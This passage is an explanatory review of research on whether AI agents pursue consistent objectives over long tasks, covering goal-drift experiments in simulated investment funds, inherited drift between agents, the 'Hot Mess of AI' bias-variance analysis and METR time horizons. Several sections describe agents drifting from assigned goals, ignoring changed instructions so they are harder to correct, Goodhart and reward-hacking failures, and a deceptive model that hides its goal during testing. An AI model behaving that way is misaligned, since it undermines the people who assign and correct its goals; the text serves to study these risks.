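An agent can also have the same goal throughout and still choose inconsistently, because it wrongly predicts its own later choices. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study agents made from a model that has learned to predict behaviour one action at a time. The agent chooses each action in proportion to how often that action occurs in successful runs. This calculation assumes that later actions will follow the behaviour the model originally learned to predict, but the agent will choose those actions too, and will choose better ones. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence, but it doesn't involve circular preferences.

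The example is a race in the mountains. The runner first chooses between a fast trail over a ridge and a slow one through a forest. The ridge trail forks, and one branch leads to the finish while the other ends in a chasm. Both branches of the forest trail reach the finish, but they are slower, and a runner who takes either one succeeds only three times in four. The runner's old habit is to choose at random at every fork.

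In 1,000 random runs, 500 take the ridge and 250 of those succeed. The other 500 go through the forest and 375 succeed. Ridge runs make up 250 of the 625 successes, or 40%, so the agent takes the ridge 40% of the time. But the agent would never end up in the chasm, because no successful run does. It would therefore always succeed on the ridge, compared with 75% of the time in the forest. It still takes the forest in 60% of runs because its choice of trail allows for the risk of falling into the chasm, even though it would never fall.

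The usual cure is to let the agent act, keep the successful runs and retrain the model on them. In 1,000 of the agent's own runs, all 400 on the ridge succeed, along with 450 of the 600 in the forest. The retrained agent therefore takes the ridge in 400 out of 850 runs, or 47%. Each further round multiplies the odds of taking the ridge by 1/0.75, or 4/3:

| Rounds of retraining | Takes the ridge | Succeeds |
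|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 85% |
| 1 | 47% | 87% |
| 2 | 54% | 89% |
| 5 | 74% | 93% |
| 10 | 92% | 98% |

These figures agree with a theorem in Karwowski and Douglas's paper. When each action has a predictable result, selecting for success k times in a row gives the same agent as selecting once with every run's chance of success raised to the power k. The agent in the last row was selected 11 times, once at the start and ten times in retraining, so its odds of taking the ridge should be 0.5/0.75¹¹, or about 11.8 to 1, a probability of about 92%. Karwowski and Douglas also prove that retraining never makes the agent do worse on average, and that it eventually leads to the best possible behaviour if the original model gave every action some chance.

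Longer tasks make the original mistake much worse. Suppose the ridge trail had ten forks in a row, each with a chasm on one side. Only one random runner in 1,024 would get across, so the first agent would take the ridge about 0.13% of the time, even though it would never take a wrong turn there. It would need 24 rounds of retraining to choose the ridge more than half the time. Such an agent becomes consistent by training on its own long runs, and a long horizon alone isn't enough.

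The first agent's mistake also keeps it close to the old habits. When actions have predictable results, the agent reproduces exactly the mixture of successful runs that those habits would have produced. The planner used the same step-by-step calculation to select whole plans from the top tenth, whereas this agent selects successful runs. In the original race, this makes no run more than 1.6 times as likely as before. After endless retraining, the agent always takes the ridge, which makes the winning run four times as likely, or 2,048 times as likely in the version with ten forks. Staying near ordinary behaviour limits hidden harm, so retraining that makes an agent more consistent also loosens that limit.

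Each round of retraining is mild. The first discards 15% of the runs and the tenth only 2.5%. The rounds add up because they all use the same standard of success. If every second round instead favoured the forest by a factor of 4/3, the agent's preference for the ridge would alternate between 40% and 47%. So in this case, the agent's choices become consistent because the training rounds share a consistent objective.

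The result is less clear-cut when outcomes depend partly on luck, because an agent that selects for success then treats good luck as something it can choose and is too optimistic about risky actions. Karwowski and Douglas ran tests in 140 small random environments, with between 4 and 122 states each. Over four rounds of retraining, an agent's average reward rose as its incoherence fell, and the two changes had an average correlation of 0.98. They didn't test language models. Developers already train language-model agents on their own attempts, which ought to reduce the problem on tasks like those in training and leave more of it on tasks that need long chains of unfamiliar choices.

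### Direction from outside the agent

A run can also get its consistency from something outside the agent, such as a written plan, a set of tests or a person who checks the results. The walker with the drifting objective typically gets about 1,400 units from its start in 10,000 steps. If it rereads a plan every 100 steps and turns back to the original direction each time, it covers about 63 units in that direction between readings on average, or about 6,300 over the whole run. It still drifts as fast as before, but it gets more than four times as far, even if the plan is wrong and sends it in the wrong direction.

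Tests reject steps instead of redirecting them. If a team accepts a change to a program only when all the existing tests still pass, it keeps the working parts whatever each programmer was trying to do. Proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step of a mathematical argument, are stricter. A lemma stays proved once a checker has verified it, and anyone can use it for another purpose.

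In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that this can happen, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided the work.

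Staff put the agents into groups whose members could message each other. They gave some groups the versions of the problem that required proving that the equations never break down, and other groups the versions that required proving that they can, so the groups' objectives contradicted each other. At first the agents also worked on other open problems, including a related one about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize problems and gave them the solution to the related problem. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas, and passed these on to the others. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through.

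The proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents had sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof for the Lean proof checker and verifying it. This check confirmed the final result, but most of the direction during the search came from the problem statements and the staff's decisions.

This was strong optimization in the sense of net progress, even though many of the agents' objectives changed or conflicted along the way. The conflict did little harm because a failed attempt to prove one answer doesn't undo work on the other. The run as a whole still had a consistent objective, since the official problem stayed the same and staff kept moving effort toward whatever seemed most likely to solve it. The agents also had more in common than one would guess from their instructions, because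 they ran on versions of the same model. So the result is good evidence that a long, varied run can make a lot of progress when someone outside it keeps the objective fixed, but it is little evidence about whether the agents would have been consistent on their own.

Earlier work by people also gave the agents outside direction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build a breakdown by combining infinitely many well-behaved flows. Their version needed a force that wasn't smooth, and removing that flaw was the main remaining step. So the agents were partly continuing research the two had pursued for years.

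Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to check that the computer verified the statement mathematicians meant. This is fairly easy for a famous problem with an official wording. Most agents instead work toward a set of software tests or a sales figure, which matches what people want much less exactly. Keeping such a target fixed makes a run just as consistent, which also makes it easier for many mild steps to add up to a Goodhart failure.

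## Do AI agents keep to one objective over long tasks?

Theory doesn't settle whether acting over long periods makes an agent's choices consistent, but researchers have begun to measure it. Some follow an AI agent through one long run to see whether it moves away from its assigned goal, which is called goal drift. Others give a model the same task many times and check whether it makes the same mistakes each time. An agent can do well on one test and badly on the other, for example if it sticks to a single goal throughout each run but picks a new one whenever it starts again. Both kinds of test are relevant to net progress, but none of these studies measured departure from a base distribution.

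### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. At each step, representing one quarter of a year, the agent bought and sold shares. Its instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and each goal called for different shares. The agent also received news articles and emails that pushed it toward the other goal without telling it to switch. An email might argue that higher returns would help pension funds.

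The drift score compares a run under pressure with an undisturbed one. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right shares when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition.

All four models drifted over 30 quarters. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. When the goal was to minimise emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A firmer instruction, which described this as the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift.

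In a harder test, the agent had to switch goals by itself. Its instructions were to pursue profit as a means until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, it never scored above zero for drift in its purchases, though it sometimes kept a few shares that it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In general, the models were worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones, so the fund could still hold shares bought for profit after the agent had returned to cutting emissions.

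The length of the run explains little of this drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, the agents became more likely to fail as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern in their own transcripts, but the evidence is tentative because most of the correlations in this part of the study weren't statistically significant.

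### Drift that passes from one agent to the next

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, usually ten times per experiment. They gave the models a very explicit instruction to maximise profits. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 quarters of pressure.

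Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini, which does drift, manage the fund for 30 quarters, and gave its transcript to a newer model to continue for ten more. In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions to cutting emissions, without telling it.

| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After the change in its own instructions |
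|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched to the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched to the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal, but didn't fully return to it | Switched to the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal, but didn't fully return to it | Usually switched |
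| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched to the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopted some of the drift | Kept to the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept to the old goal |

When the inherited transcript was longer and included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones.

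The effect depends a lot on the task. In a second simulation, the agents ordered the queue in an emergency room, and nearly all of them recovered from GPT-4o mini's transcript. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. The agents were assigned to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and pressured to treat the sickest first, so drift isn't always a change for the worse.

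Inherited drift matters most when many agents work on a task in turn. Suppose 50 agents each do one shift, and each has a 1% chance of drifting during it. If every new agent returns to the assigned goal, about 1% of the shifts are spent on the wrong goal. If agents always inherit drift and never recover, the share rises to 22% on average, and the last agent has a 39% chance of working toward the wrong goal. But a moderate ability to recover is enough to stop drift from building up. If each new agent has a 50% chance of recovering, the share is about 2%.

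An agent that drifts from its assigned goal may still pursue a single goal consistently. In the experiment with the rewritten instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B without reasoning were more consistent than the researchers wanted. Nearly all the runs followed either the old goal or the new one, and very few mixed the two. A developer who changes an agent's instructions partway to limit its progress in any one direction might therefore find that it carries on as before. Menon and colleagues also point out that an agent that resists drift could be harder to correct if its goal is bad.

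### The same question thirty times

A different group of researchers, in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, looked at consistency between attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high has only bias, while one that reads 20 grams too high or low at random has only variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model fails the same way every time and 1 if its failures have no systematic part.

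The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer to one question about disconnection on almost every attempt, though they chose that example because it was among the most variable.

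On a single software test, error-incoherence equals the agent's success rate. If an agent passes the test on a fraction p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. An agent that always fails therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, and an agent that passes nine times out of ten has one of 0.9.

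### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, for all the models and kinds of task they measured. In another analysis, length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The formula doesn't make error-incoherence rise automatically on harder tasks, although one reader of the work called the rise obvious because people and machines alike make more random mistakes on such tasks. On a single test, an agent that succeeds less often has a *lower* error-incoherence. For the measure to rise on a set of harder tasks, failures have to shift from a few tests that the agent always fails to many that it sometimes fails, so the rise reflects how these models fail.

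It is harder to tell whether the length itself matters. Models reason for longer on difficult questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question that had more reasoning than the median with those that had less. Accuracy was about the same, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. A critic replied that the cause might still lie in the questions. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, whereas a long one can support any of them, so long reasoning would go with varied answers in any model. The correlation is useful for predicting failures either way, but it doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the incoherence.

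By contrast, deliberately giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning helps models detect and correct their mistakes.

Averaging several answers had a much larger effect. The researchers had o4-mini attempt each GPQA question 320 times and averaged E answers at a time. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging ten answers cuts the total error by 45% and reduces error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09. The remaining error is mostly systematic, much like the error that several proxies share. This works for answers to questions, but an agent can't average repeated attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

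### Does consistency increase with size?

The results on model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, they became more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues saw a broadly similar pattern in Gemma 3 and Llama 3, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence didn't rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

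Some of the rise in incoherence on hard questions may come from larger models getting better at the task. A small model that always fails a software test has an error-incoherence of 0 on it, and a larger model that passes half the time has 0.5. The larger model's higher score reflects its partial success and doesn't mean it has become worse at pursuing a goal. The question-answering results mostly use a different version of the measure, based on KL divergence, but Hägele and colleagues report that the versions behave similarly.

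They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer. The task was to reach the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others, by taking very short steps of equal length. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from thousands of example paths. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Error-incoherence also grew along the path, because each step starts from wherever earlier mistakes have left the model.

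Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. This is closely relevant to long runs of mild choices, because the runs spread out even though every step had the same objective. But the models always chose the most likely next digit, so the spread came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same path.

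#### An earlier survey

The third piece of evidence about size is a survey published in 2023 by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper. Four people listed AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions, 60 in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent.

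Critics of the survey noted that simple behaviour is easier to describe as the pursuit of one goal. A thermostat seems perfectly consistent because it does one thing, while a large company does thousands of things, some of which conflict. Only 11 people ranked the entries, so the survey is weak evidence about how future AI systems will fail. But the comparison is some evidence against the need for a shared objective, because the company changes the world far more than the thermostat does. People who think a shared objective is necessary can reply that a company's departments still share a budget and an owner who wants a profit.

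### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected to its use of "incoherence" for a share of error, when most readers take the word to mean that an agent doesn't pursue any goal effectively. A co-author replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and added that they hadn't studied whether a model's mistakes within a single transcript were related. In the revised version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues write about incoherence in *errors* and describe their results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents.

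RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of its experiments. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two were the survey and the toy optimizer. The results from actual language models, which are the most relevant, were mixed. The revised post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, which seems right.

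Another disagreement was about what to expect by default. The paper points out that systems that optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small share of all systems whose state changes over time. RobertM answered that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and developers have built those. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, because developers have to work hard for every such property. It is still unclear which property they will achieve first, and AI companies are working very hard on agents that can finish long tasks.

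#### When errors are rare

RobertM's most important objection concerns a very capable model that hardly ever makes mistakes. Such a model could have a high error-incoherence, and RobertM doubted that this should reassure anyone about its goals. A calculation supports the doubt. Suppose a model chooses among four answers, and compare one that always gives the same wrong answer when it errs with one whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three. With the squared-error version of the measure, error-incoherence on a single question is:

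| Share of attempts that are right | Always the same wrong answer | Wrong answers spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.993 |

The measure clearly distinguishes between the two when the model is usually wrong, but both score close to 1 when it is usually right, even though one makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that it would still be much better if errors were mostly variable. If a model sometimes pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would at least differ between copies of the model and from one moment to the next. Companies are working to reduce the total error, but it is not yet clear what the remaining failures will look like.

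The distance formula for random walks gives a way to weigh this. For two independent attempts at the same task, the average correlation between their errors is bias² divided by total error, which is

r = 1 − error-incoherence.

With an error-incoherence of 0.99, r is 0.01. If a company runs the same task 10,000 times and the errors' effects add up, the total is about ten times what it would be if the errors had no systematic part. Sohl-Dickstein is therefore right that variable errors accumulate more slowly, but a small bias can still matter a great deal in a system that millions of people use.

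Hägele and colleagues expect systematic errors to dominate where the training objective is wrong. More capable models should get closer to the objective they were trained on, and if that differs from what people want, the difference remains. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals. Their tasks had clear right answers, so this kind of error was rare.

The tests also could not have detected a model that hides its goal. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome its developers didn't want. The commenter RobertM had earlier suggested that such a model might seem friendly during testing, with errors that looked inconsistent. Both claims can be true because the measure depends on which situations the researchers test.

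### A straight path to a different place each time

Even if a model's errors vary completely from one attempt to the next, each attempt may have a clear direction. Consider three walkers who each take 10,000 steps of one unit, and whose target is 10,000 units to the north:

| Walker | Typical distance from the start | Error-incoherence over many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a random direction for each step | 100 | 0.0001 |
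| Picks a random direction at the start and keeps to it | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Always walks south | 10,000 | 0 |

Error-incoherence compares the end points of different attempts. By that measure the first walker is far more consistent than the second, because it fails in nearly the same way every time, by staying near the start. But net progress depends on whether the steps *within* an attempt point the same way, and only the second walker's do. An agent like the second walker would optimize strongly in every run, toward a target that nobody could predict.

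One defender of the paper thought an agent was unlikely to pick a goal at random and stick to it, because it would have to remember its choice. If it forgot from one day to the next, it would keep picking new goals and make no progress. But a language model's transcript can serve as that memory. In the fund experiments, agents tended to continue whatever pattern was already in the transcript, even one that another model had started. The same tendency could keep an agent on a randomly chosen goal for a whole run.

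Measurements of how much an agent's errors vary also leave out its successful attempts. An agent that completes a task in 27 of 30 attempts reaches the same result 27 times, perhaps by 27 different routes. If that result is a proxy for what people want, Goodhart's law applies to those 27 successes, even though none of them counts as an error.

### What fails as tasks get longer

The main models in *The Hot Mess of AI* came out in the first half of 2025, and only some of its tasks required long series of actions. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what goes wrong in such series. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that even a perfect agent would need or by combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.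 A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

As tasks got longer, poor planning and forgetting became the most common causes of failure. For example, agents divided the work badly or forgot a condition they had been given at the start. An agent can make these mistakes without adopting a new goal. If it forgets "but don't touch anyone else's files", it may pursue the rest of its task as consistently as before. Forgetting can therefore make a run less successful by the user's standards while the agent's behavior remains strongly directed.

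### Tasks that take a person a week

The best evidence that AI agents can keep to an objective is that the length of the tasks they can complete has grown very fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this length with the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the longest time horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, although the 95% confidence interval was wide (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long.

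Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

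The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

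An agent's time horizon gives an upper bound on how often it loses its goal. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing for good in each stretch of work that would take a human an hour. A five-hour horizon then implies a failure rate of about 13% per hour, and a 40-hour horizon implies 1.7%. These rates include every kind of failure, so the chance of permanently abandoning the goal can't be higher on METR's tasks. Even at 1.7% per hour, the agent would complete only about 70 minutes' worth of human work with 98% reliability.

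This is consistent with the findings on variable errors. On a task with a single pass-or-fail test, an agent working at its time horizon has an error-incoherence of 0.5, because it passes half the time, while an older agent that always fails the task has an error-incoherence of 0. As agents improve, their results on week-long tasks can therefore become more variable, even as their successful runs stay on task for longer than any earlier agent could.

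Most of the tasks behind these figures have answers that a computer can check, so an agent's consistency on them comes partly from external checks. METR's update also included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These may be failures of skill rather than of consistency, but it is hard to tell, because measuring drift requires a clear idea of what counts as staying on target.
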